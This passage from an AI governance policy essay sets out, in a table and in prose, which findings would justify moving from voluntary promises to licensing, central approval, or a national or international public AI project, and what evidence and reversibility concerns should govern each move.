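| Labs keep missing warnings or hiding accidents that an inspector would have caught | From promises to a licence |
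| A regulator finds a serious danger but can't act before the harm occurs | From a licence to orders, under a procedure that a court can review |
| Departments use contracts or orders to remove safety limits | From contracts and orders back to a licence, under an agency that doesn't buy the product |
| Thieves take weights from labs that had met the government's strictest security rules | From several labs to one secure site, if tests show that it would do better |
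| Licensed labs still cut safety work to keep up with one another | From a licence to central approval of training, and then to a single project if that fails |
| One lab pulls so far ahead that rivals and its government may soon be unable to check it | From a private lab to a public project, preferably under several democracies |
| A national project alarms other countries, and allies offer money, chips and inspectors to share it | From a national project to an international one |

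Even with one of these findings, a move to a public project should require evidence that the government has a team able to run it, that someone outside its management can stop it, and that its expected accident risk, including the risk during the transfer, is below the labs' combined risk. If the state can't meet these conditions, the same finding is a reason to strengthen the licence instead.

Waiting for clear evidence is risky, because some of it might come only from a catastrophe. Governments can reduce that risk by drafting the laws and treaty for a public project in advance, as the Intelsat plan recommends, so that they don't have to improvise the project after a disaster.

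The moves also differ in how easily a country could reverse them, and those that are harder to reverse need stronger evidence. A government that licensed five labs could still merge them later, but splitting them up again would be very hard, because one powerful organisation would control all the staff, computers and models and would have strong reasons to resist.
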